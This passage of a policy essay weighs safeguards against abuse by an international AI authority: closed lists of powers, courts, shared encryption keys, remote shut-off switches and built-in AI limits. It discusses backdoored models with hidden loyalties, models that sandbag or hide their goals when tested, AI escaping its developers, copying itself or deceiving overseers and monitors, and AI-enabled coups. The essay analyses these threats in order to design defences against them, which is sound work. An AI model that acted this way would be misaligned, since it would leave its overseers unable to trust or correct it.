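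The authority's equipment might outlast it too. If chips needed regular permission to operate, closing the office that issued it could stop data centres all over the world. To prevent that, members would have to keep the office open or give its secret keys to someone else, who would then have the power to switch the chips off. Chips that kept working until they received a valid order to stop would avoid a sudden shutdown, but the keys for sending that order would still exist. To undo the authority completely, its members would have to destroy those keys or replace the chips.

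## Checks against abuse by the agency

Closing an international AI authority would stop it from abusing its powers, but it would also remove whatever protection it gave against dangerous AI. Members would usually rather block a particular abuse and keep the authority running. They could try to do this with legal rules, locks on the chips and model weights, limits trained into the AI, or the means to attack the authority's data centres. Most of these checks also delay the authority when it has good reason to act quickly.

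### A closed list of powers

The treaty could list all the authority's powers and state that its purposes give it no others. This would rule out the reasoning that the International Court of Justice used in 1949 to find unwritten powers in the UN's purposes. An authority that could inspect data centres and cap training runs could not start licensing university courses on the grounds that they had become relevant to superintelligence.

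AI changes quickly, so the drafters would be tempted to add a clause for unforeseen needs. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had only the powers its treaties gave it, but Article 308 let its governments fill gaps by unanimous vote. In 2002 the governments combined this article with two others on sanctions against countries to freeze the money of suspected terrorists, including the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. The European Court of Justice's *Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat’s funds* (2008) shows that the judges accepted this use of the treaty but struck down the freeze for other reasons.

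Without such a clause, the authority would need a formal amendment, which could take years, to deal with a new danger. The drafters could allow temporary additions that lapse after ninety days, though a frightened council might keep renewing them.

### Separate inspectors, judges and enforcers

If the same officials look for violations, decide who is guilty and choose the punishment, a government that captures their office controls all three steps. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical staff inspect, but the Executive Council decides whether a violation occurred and how to respond. A separate court could require an accuser to show its evidence before the council punished anyone. A court would help little if the same two countries appointed the judges, or if it saw only the intelligence that one of them chose to share.

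Courts are also slow. A tribunal ruled in José Bustani's favour fifteen months after the OPCW dismissed him. International judges can work faster when their rules set short deadlines. In November 1997 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea received its first case, about the tanker *Saiga*, which Guinea had seized. Three weeks later it ordered Guinea to release the ship in return for a financial guarantee, but Guinea kept it until the end of February. An AI authority's court would have the same difficulty with a government that delayed obeying its orders.

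### Votes, money and publicity

A high voting threshold protects small members from the largest one, but it also makes every decision harder. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for the rest. Her design is for a project run by the American government, but the rule would suit an international one too. A simple majority could pause a training run for a day, while releasing the model weights would need a supermajority. Members would still argue about what counts as reversible, because a company might lose its lead during even a short pause.

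A strong member can also pressure the authority by withholding its dues. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in the early 1950s, avoided this by taxing coal and steel producers directly. The tax could not exceed 1 percent of the value of their output unless two-thirds of the governments agreed. An AI authority could tax new chips in a similar way. But the members would then be less able to cut off its funding if it misbehaved, so they would need to cap the tax and vote regularly on renewing it.

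Publishing votes does little to expose the informal pressure that Randall Stone describes, because that pressure often works before anyone votes. The authority could also publish a list of the inspections that its staff proposed and its leaders dropped. Outsiders might then notice that inspectors never visited one country's sites. Publishing the list immediately would warn the owners of suspicious sites, so the authority would have to wait months, and the skipped inspections might already have done harm by then.

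Employees would often be the first to know about an abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel based on one at the American nuclear regulator, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical complaint and try to resolve it. A representative can speak for the employee to keep her name secret. Managers at American agencies have sometimes punished dissenters even where the rules forbid it. An international employee would be more exposed to retaliation, because organisations like the UN generally have immunity from national courts. If she lost her job, she might also have to return to the country whose government she had accused.

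In the same design, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and the board would decide within several more hours whether to extend it. A spy on the staff could misuse this power, but only for a short time. Staff can act quickly because the halt needs only one person's judgment and a false alarm delays the project by only a few hours.

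### Sunset clauses and the right to leave

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date, so those who want to keep it must find the votes to renew it. The clause would help most against a ban on AI that would otherwise remain in force because nobody acted to lift it.

Members can also vote to remove a treaty's expiry date. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of twenty-five years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, giving up a regular chance to bargain with the five recognised nuclear powers over disarmament. The Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired on schedule after fifty years, but by then the European Union was ready to take over its work.

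A renewal vote can end useful scrutiny too. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, while the panel was examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. If every power of an AI authority needed renewal by consensus, the United States or China could close the authority by withholding consent. The drafters could reduce this danger by requiring renewal only for the power to forbid training, so that inspectors would keep their access and records if that power lapsed.

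The right to leave could also protect weak members, but the MIRI agreement makes leaving very difficult. A milder treaty could let a country withdraw from the authority's budget and research rules but keep it bound by the training limit. The country would still have to admit inspectors, so it could not escape an authority that abused its inspections. If the country could also drop the training limit, it could start an AI race within months.

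### How courts came to review Security Council sanctions

Kadi's case shows how courts can restrain an international body they have no authority over. In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council's members listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, which required every UN member to freeze his money. The European Community froze it without telling him the evidence against him.

Kadi challenged the freeze in the European courts and lost at first. In 2005 the lower court held that it had almost no power to review the freeze, because European governments must obey the Security Council and the UN Charter overrides European law. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It said that reviewing the European regulation that carried out the UN's decision did not challenge the decision's standing in international law. It found that the regulation violated Kadi's rights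 to defend himself, to a legal remedy and to property.

The judges did not require the authorities to warn a suspect before freezing his money, since he could use the warning to move it. The authorities had to give him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards and let him reply. The court also kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct their mistakes.

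They listed Kadi again that year, and he sued again. The European Court of Justice's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013) reports the final ruling that the European Union could not restrict him without evidence of his involvement in terrorism. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), judges must check that each reason for a listing has a "solid factual basis" and disregard any for which they have not received enough evidence. The UN had already lifted its own sanctions on Kadi in 2012, as The Peninsula's *EU court rejects sanctions against Saudi businessman* (2013) notes.

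#### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council changed its procedure while these cases were going on. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to be removed from the list. At first she could only advise. In June 2011 the Council strengthened her role so that if she recommends removing a name, the sanctions on that person end after sixty days unless all fifteen members of the committee vote to keep them or one member takes the case to the full Council. The United Nations reported that the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, had put forward thirteen requests in her first year.

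In the 2011 resolution, the UN Security Council recognised "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to its sanctions. It had good reason to worry about them, because it relies on governments to freeze money, and European governments might have had to choose between obeying the Council and obeying their own courts.

According to the UN *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), by September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases that went through the whole of the new procedure, and it had removed the name in 71 of them, or 70 percent. This suggests that many people would have stayed under sanctions without good reason if nobody had reviewed their cases. The 70 percent figure may not hold for the whole list, because people with weak cases may not apply.

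The Ombudsperson is much weaker than a court. He considers whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now, so he never rules on whether the original decision was right. The committee removed Yassine Chekkouri's name in August 2024, after he had waited fourteen months. In the two cases that ended during that half-year, seven governments did not answer the Ombudsperson's requests for information. A UN cash shortage was disrupting his travel to interview petitioners, and his office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat. His mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, so the Council has to keep renewing the office that reviews its decisions.

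The office also covers only one list, of people linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. In 2011 the Council moved the Taliban's names to a separate list. Anyone on the Taliban list who wants to be removed without a government's support has to apply through the "Focal Point", an office that passes requests on but does not make recommendations.

#### What an AI authority could copy

The 2008 judgment suggests a way to combine speed with a fair hearing. An order to stop a training run could take effect immediately and lapse after thirty days unless the authority convinced an independent judge to extend it. This would work for orders that the authority can reverse, but not for irreversible actions such as bombing a data centre.

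The standard of evidence would cause more trouble. Much of the evidence about secret AI projects would come from spies, and an intelligence service that refused to reveal its source even to the judge would lose the case. Governments might then prefer to act alone.

Kadi could sue in Europe because the Security Council needed European governments to carry out its decision. An authority that could switch off chips remotely would not need their help, so a national court would have no regulation to strike down. The European cases also did not directly help people in countries without independent courts. A Chinese company, for example, could not realistically ask a Chinese judge to overrule an order that Beijing had approved.

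### Sharing control of data centres and model weights

Physical or technical barriers might still restrain a government that ignores a court. MacAskill's joint AGI project would use several kinds, including keeping half of its computing power outside the United States, much as the planners of 1946 wanted to scatter atomic plants. The distance would slow large training runs, because the chips exchange results constantly and would lose time waiting for each other. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel through 6,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from the eastern United States to western Europe. More sites would also give thieves more targets.

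A government that seized half of the chips could still run a very capable model if the weights were stored beside them. The members could therefore encrypt the weights and divide the key so that any k of the n members could rebuild the key, but fewer could not. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose five countries want any three of them to be able to unlock the weights. They choose a curve y = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret key and a and b are random numbers. Each country receives one point on the curve. Three points determine such a curve, so any three countries can calculate s. Two points fit infinitely many such curves, one for every possible value of s, so two countries cannot tell which value is right.

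With s = 7, a = 3 and b = 2, the five countries (x = 1 to 5) would hold the values 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three could recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock.

When k = 3 and n = 5, any three countries can collude to misuse the weights. Any three can also block a legitimate use, because the remaining two do not have enough shares. In general, it takes n − k + 1 members to block a use. The table assumes, for illustration, that five countries act independently, each with a 10 percent chance of joining an abuse and a 10 percent chance of failing to use its share in a real emergency.

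| Shares needed | Members who can block | Chance that enough members join an abuse | Chance that too few act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 8 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

But countries do not act independently. If three of the five were close allies, a threshold of three would give their alliance complete control. In Forethought's published plan, six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The United States and the four countries that already share intelligence with it would need only one more partner. Together they could also block the other founders, since any four founders can prevent decryption. In theory, the other eight founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States.

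The internet's address system already depends on a shared key. At each of two sites, ICANN, which coordinates the system, needs at least three of seven outside keyholders to use the master key that protects it. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one of the regular ceremonies at which the key is used by four days. That April, when the pandemic prevented travel, keyholders sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who carried out the ceremony for them. This was sensible, and the keyholders could watch online, but for one day ICANN held keys that outsiders were meant to hold. An AI authority might find similar reasons to collect its members' shares during a crisis.

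Dividing the key protects stored weights much better than weights in use. A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and whoever controls the building might copy them then. Specially protected chips would make this harder, but the members would have to trust the chipmaker. Whoever created the key might also have kept a copy, unless the members generated it together.

#### Shut-off switches

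MacAskill's plan does not specify whether the leader of one founding country could shut down the data centres without the others' agreement. If so, each leader could demand favours in return for leaving the project running. If several had to agree, a government that seized the project would only need to keep enough of the others on its side to prevent a shutdown.

A remote switch also needs a connection to the data centre, which hackers could attack. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the machines off from outside networks to protect the weights, and she acknowledges that this rules out a remote switch. Couriers could instead deliver a new permission to the chips every week, signed by the required number of countries. A government that seized the building could use the chips for at most a week, provided it could not alter them. But a late delivery might also stop legitimate work.

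### Limits inside the AI

An authority that replaced soldiers and officials with AI would no longer employ people who might refuse its orders. Developers could make up for this by training the AI to refuse illegal orders. Such a system would check each order against the law and comply, refuse or ask a human for confirmation.

This would not stop a council that had the power to change the law. The AI would also need a short list of things it must never do, whatever the council decided, such as falsifying a vote or disabling a member's switch. MacAskill's draft treaty suggests a related limit against the AI being loyal to any single country or person. The AI could also check orders mathematically. If the rules required three countries to approve the use of force, it could refuse to act without three valid digital signatures.

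People can get round such refusals by lying to the model or splitting a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Refusals could also do harm in an emergency, for example if the AI declined to shut down a dangerous data centre because one country's signature was in the wrong format.

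#### Audits for hidden loyalties

Somebody who helped train the AI might also make it secretly loyal to one person or government. It could behave normally for years, then change sides when it saw a particular phrase. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated a simple version of this by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

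Auditors can look for a hidden loyalty in the training data, in the model's answers, or in the patterns of numbers inside the model while it works. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. An AI authority's members would therefore want access to the weights and training data of its systems, although an auditor with the weights could also steal them.

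Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly or hide its goals. Auditing is also slow compared with the pace of AI progress that worries MacAskill. If a project produced a better model every few weeks, several rival governments might not finish a thorough audit of one model before the next arrived.

### States that keep the means to halt the authority

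All the checks described so far rely on the authority's own rules or equipment. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would leave some means of enforcement with the authority's members. It builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage each other's projects, and adds a central body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources.

This organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and supervise AI development there. Its executive would have strong powers, like the executive of the Coal and Steel Community, but a parliament could dismiss it. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences against AI-related threats. Its members would gradually regain control of computing power as the situation stabilised.

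A large minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could halt the organisation by switching off its data centres remotely. In an extreme case, any state with suitable missiles could destroy a data centre on its own. The organisation would build its data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scattering them, as MacAskill proposes, protects them from their host countries but makes them harder for everyone else to watch and destroy.

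The low threshold makes capture much harder. In an organisation of fifty states, any fifteen could stop an abuse, so whoever took it over would have to keep at least thirty-six on its side. But members could use the switch against each other, because it is meant to work on data centres that a state has kept for itself. Fifteen states could shut down the data centres of a country they disliked, or threaten to do so during a trade dispute. The proposal allows for a threshold above 50 percent, which would reduce this danger but make an abusive majority harder to stop.

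Only a few countries have suitable missiles, including those most likely to capture the organisation. An attack would be quick but could start a war, so members might tolerate a long series of small abuses before anyone fired.

### What an extra veto costs

In the table of shared keys, each additional share required makes abuse less likely but failure to act more likely. Requiring votes or court approvals has much the same effect. Suppose an AI system has escaped its developers and is copying itself between data centres. If all five members must approve a shutdown, one government can prevent it because it hopes to learn from the system, or simply because its minister cannot be reached.

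Members can choose in advance what happens when they disagree. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions but provided that they would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, and no other member could stop it. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The procedure prevented a deadlock in the vote, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force.

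An AI authority could make a brief halt easy to order and a long one hard to maintain. Two of five members might be able to stop a training run for three days, three to extend the halt to a month, and four to make it permanent. The authority would have to count repeated halts as one. Otherwise, two members could stop a project indefinitely by ordering one short halt after another. This arrangement would suit training runs, where delay is usually the safer mistake, but it would be much less suitable for a power grid or a hospital system, where even a short shutdown could kill people.

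Preparation can save some time without removing anyone's veto. In 1959 the American government created a system for urgent intelligence warnings, which within a year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Members of an AI authority could appoint representatives who were always on call and had permission to vote, though they would still need time to judge whether a warning was true.

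### If the authority's AI is far stronger than its overseers

If superintelligence ran an authority's offices, factories and weapons, the authority's leaders could ignore court rulings and budget cuts. Members could still vote to dismiss those leaders, but they would have to enforce the vote against the most capable AI in the world. They might also be voting on evidence that the same AI had selected and explained.

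The mathematics of a shared key would prevent any AI, however capable, from calculating the key from too few shares. But an AI could break into the computers that held the other shares, or deceive the officials who guarded them. It might also have copied its weights to another site long before anyone tried to switch it off. Missiles would remain a threat to the authority until it developed a defence against them or moved its machines somewhere its members could not find.

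Limits built into the AI are the only checks here that might become more effective as it became more capable, because a better system could recognise an illegal order that a weaker one would miss. But it is hard to know whether the limits are real. Overseers who did not understand the AI would have to trust the people who trained it, or use other AI systems to examine it. If those systems were much weaker, the AI might fool them too.

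If several members each kept AI about as strong as the authority's, they would have a better chance of detecting abuse and defending themselves. But a joint project with a monopoly is supposed to prevent this, and more governments would then have systems they might misuse or lose control of. Unequal access to AI would be much less of a problem with an authority that only enforced a ban, because its overseers could use the same existing models as its staff.

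A joint project's members would therefore have to rely mainly on checks that worked before its AI got too far ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical staff to show that continuing was safe before training, after the first main stage of training, before the project used the model for its own work, and before the model got wider access to computers or data. Each time, the board would need a supermajority to continue. The person who would carry out an emergency halt would have no contact with the model, so that the model could not talk them out of halting. She thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that such a project would probably have to pause.

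## The reply that an uncontrolled race concentrates power more

Supporters of an international AI authority often answer fears of tyranny by describing what would happen without one. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse much of what the MIRI agreement creates, including centralised data centres, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they think an uncontrolled race carries a far greater risk. A private company, perhaps working with part of a government, would probably build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world.

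Those people would not need a treaty or a council vote, and a company can make its most important decisions in a private meeting. Someone who wanted to abuse the MIRI authority would have to win over at least one great power, and hundreds of inspectors and officials might notice. Scher and colleagues add that many of the powers they propose have precedents, since the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting abuse through shared control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

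Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, made a similar point in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He said that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have "a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world". But he also questioned whether it makes sense to talk about controlling one. This complicates the reply, because MIRI expects that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. On that view, a race is more likely to leave no human in charge than to leave ten people in charge. The argument about tyranny should therefore persuade people who are more optimistic than MIRI about keeping AI obedient.

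### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group take over a country.

First, AI could replace the people a ruler depends on. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes disobey. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A head of state whose drones and ministries ran on AI that obeyed only him would not face such a refusal.

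Second, the loyalty could be secret. A model with a hidden loyalty to a few people at an AI company might help build its successors and pass the loyalty on, perhaps eventually to the systems that run an army. The plotters might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. The head of a leading project might use millions of copies of a model to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in military computers and design weapons, before anyone outside the project knew the model existed.

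Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this. The first route also requires governments to hand over weapons and offices to AI, which would probably take years and give legislatures time to object, but the second and third could begin inside one company.

All three mechanisms could also operate inside an international project that built superintelligence for its members, so they support Scher and colleagues' ban much better than they support a joint monopoly. They also support other measures. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems, and forbidding AI to assist in coups. A single country could do most of this by law.

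### How concentrated frontier AI is now

Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) describes the frontier as "a two-horse race". The table gives his figures for late November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at the current rate | $81 billion | About $70 billion |
| Value of the company | About $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Commitments to pay for compute | $895 billion | $750 billion |

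The two companies rent much of their compute from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could in principle cut off a chief executive who tried to seize power. But the owners are a small group too. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that companies held about 80 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, up from 40 percent in 2019. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States.

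The best models are even less widely available than the chips. On 4 December Anthropic published charts of its progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model customers could use. OpenAI's charts had also included an unreleased model from November. The public learned about Anthropic's August model at least three months late, and might never have learned about it if the company had kept the charts private.

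Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it was so good at cyberattacks. The head of the US National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Withholding the model protected the public, but it also left a private company with a weapon that few governments could match.

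The American government soon showed its power over the company. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from both models. Miotti writes that this forced Anthropic to disable them. The Pentagon had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a rare step, according to Roytburg. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, President Trump wrote that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei.

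Scher and colleagues' small group might therefore include a president as well as company executives. The government's power makes it harder for an executive to seize control alone, but a president who wanted to rule without limits could also use that power to pressure the few companies able to help.

Amodei himself is uneasy about how much power AI companies have. He said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that this power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and warned that they could use their products to brainwash their users. He has a commercial interest in seeming responsible, but this warning seems unlikely to help him sell anything.

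### Whether the race would have one winner

Power split between two companies is still less concentrated than power held by one. Parekh gives the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI the same capability score, 174. If several projects reached superintelligence at about the same time, each might stop the others from ruling everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also assumes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI.

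A recent disclosure suggests that more competitors could join the race. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each. About 25,000 H100s running at half their top speed could do that much computation in three months, which many governments could afford. They would still need Anthropic's methods and data, and the compute for a final training run does not include all the experiments that came before it.

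*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) argues that broad participation is safer as well as fairer. It warns of a "permissioned frontier" inside a handful of companies, and compares AI to medicine and aviation, which became safer because many people could openly look for mistakes. A post defending Anthropic's policies, archived by The Code, replies that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations, as a consequence of the scaling laws (models improve predictably as developers use more compute). It says freely downloadable models help somewhat but are nowhere near enough.

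A balance between today's leading AI companies would also be less secure than it looks, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American and one government could take over both. A balance between countries would be more secure, but it would protect people only from a world tyrant. Each country's ruler could still use AI against his own citizens, though they might be able to flee abroad and foreign governments could put pressure on him.

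How long a lead lasts depends mostly on the speed of progress. At roughly the present pace, a rival six months behind can buy enough extra compute to catch up, but in MacAskill's example of an intelligence explosion it could not. People who expect the present pace to continue will therefore see the race as an ordinary contest between companies, in which today's leader may be third next year, while those who expect an explosion will think that whoever is ahead when it starts may stay ahead permanently.

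The evidence so far supports both sides. The two leading companies are almost level and China is not far behind, so leads have not lasted. But AI did only part of the research during those years, and the unusually rapid improvement in OpenAI's models since early 2026 could mean this is changing.

### What an authority would leave in place

An authority might add a new centre of power without removing the old ones. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would keep their armies and spies, and the AI companies would keep their data centres and customers. The authority would have a register of the world's chips and a right to question researchers. This is partly why Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, unlike MIRI, expect strict controls to make the concentration of power worse.

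A ban could also preserve the current leaders' advantage, because it would stop large new training runs but not the use of existing models. If the MIRI draft took effect today, Anthropic could keep its November model, and newcomers would probably have no lawful way to match it until the ban ended. In a race, a competitor might overtake that model within months. The authority could order Anthropic to share it, but each extra copy would make misuse harder to prevent.

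Scher and colleagues could fairly answer that a fixed lead is much less dangerous than a growing one. A company with a very good model from 2026 would still need human employees, customers and a government's tolerance. Legislatures would have years to decide who should have access, whereas in an intelligence explosion they might have weeks.

### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows how much the disagreement depends on a few assumptions. The percentages below are made up for illustration. They cover the same few decades for each path and include only the risk of tyranny by people, not the risk that AI escapes human control. "Lasting" refers to lock-in, where nobody can remove the rulers.

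| Path | Steps multiplied together | Chance of a lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Someone builds a superintelligence that obeys them (50 percent) × their lead lasts (30 percent) × they use it to rule everyone else (20 percent) × nobody can remove them (50 percent) | 1.5 percent |
| Ban that holds | Its strongest members capture the authority (20 percent) × its powers let them rule everyone else (10 percent) × nobody can remove them (20 percent) | 0.4 percent |
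| Joint project with a monopoly | The members build a superintelligence that obeys them (50 percent) × their lead lasts (90 percent) × whoever controls the project uses it to rule everyone else (10 percent) × nobody can remove them (50 percent) | 2.25 percent |

With these numbers, the race is almost four times as likely as the ban to end in a lasting tyranny. The ban becomes the more dangerous option if the chance that a lead lasts falls from 30 percent to below 8 percent. The same happens if the chance that a captured authority could rule everyone else rises from 10 percent to above 37.5 percent, for example because the authority could switch off chips all over the world.

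Two people could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how likely a lead is to last. Someone who expects a fast intelligence explosion might put that chance at 80 percent, which makes the race's total 4 percent, ten times the ban's. Someone who expects slow progress might put it at 5 percent, which makes the race's total 0.25 percent and the ban the more dangerous path.

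MIRI's pessimism about whether a superintelligence would obey anyone also affects the result. If the chance that it would is below about 13 percent, the race produces fewer tyrannies than the ban does. MIRI would still want the ban in that case, but to prevent extinction rather than tyranny.

A ban might fail. If the race then simply resumed, the ranking would not change, because the combined risk would lie between 0.4 and 1.5 percent. The ranking would change only if the failed ban had made the race more dangerous, perhaps because two governments had used the authority's records to get ahead of everyone else. If the ban has a 60 percent chance of holding, the later race would have to be slightly more than twice as dangerous as the original one to change the ranking.

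The joint project does worst in this example because its treaty almost guarantees it a lasting lead. To be as safe as the race, it would need a chance of abuse below 6.7 percent, a third of the race's. MacAskill's coalition of democracies might manage that if its members could restrain the United States. So the danger of an uncontrolled race can justify a monopoly only if the people who would run the monopoly are much more trustworthy than the likely winners of the race.

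### An agreement between companies

AI companies have themselves proposed limiting the race. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set out two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. One would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, though these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The other would require a company to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each limit. Where the first limit is set would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

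*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after an agent escaped from a training environment in September, and it says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

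OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, and better models have lower scores. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed limits based partly on this measure. In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures but saw serious problems with relying on this one. His main example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's internal scale. A limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss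 look worse without weakening the model. He wants companies to also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The choice of measure would therefore help determine which company wins. If the limit applied only to perplexity, the company best at reinforcement learning could pull ahead while obeying it, because perplexity does not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

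Amodei's own proposal, published the same day as OpenAI's, is mainly about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's is about how much smarter than people AI may become, according to *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had earlier suggested more than 60 days. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mostly to improve its security and alignment.

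Slowing the leader could reduce concentration directly, because a lead is worth less when progress is slow. But two weeks is very little. Even if the leader made no progress for those 14 days, a competitor would gain only about 4 percent in efficiency at a threefold yearly pace, or a factor of about 1.6 in MacAskill's intelligence explosion. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate. On its optimistic assumption that superintelligence is six generations of models away, the waiting periods would add up to twelve weeks.

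The post archived by The Code says that Anthropic prefers a pact limiting only the most capable models, and that such a pact would hurt the leading companies' business. Competitors could catch up to the limit while the leaders waited. But without outside inspectors, a leader might obey the limit in public and keep a stronger model for itself, which is the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

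The pact would also give those who write it a lot of influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI says that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but its proposal does not explain how, and a few executives would decide until someone provides a procedure.

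OpenAI's statements on power are hard to reconcile. Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", yet they want the main competitors to agree on how good their products may become. In another statement, OpenAI says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. A pact among the two or three leading companies could look much like an oligopoly, even if its members wanted to make AI safer.

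A company pact would be much less able to coerce anyone than an international authority, and so harder to use for tyranny. It would have no right to enter a competitor's data centre, and a company that disliked the limits could leave. But it would also restrain the race only weakly, since one company outside it, in China or elsewhere, could overtake all its members. The members would then have good reason to ask their governments to impose the same limits on everyone.

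OpenAI seems to expect something like this eventually. In June 2026 it wrote that it had long believed there should be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects. If governments founded that organisation after the companies had agreed on measures and limits, they would probably adopt much of what the companies had written, so the companies would have shaped the authority's rules before any government voted on them.
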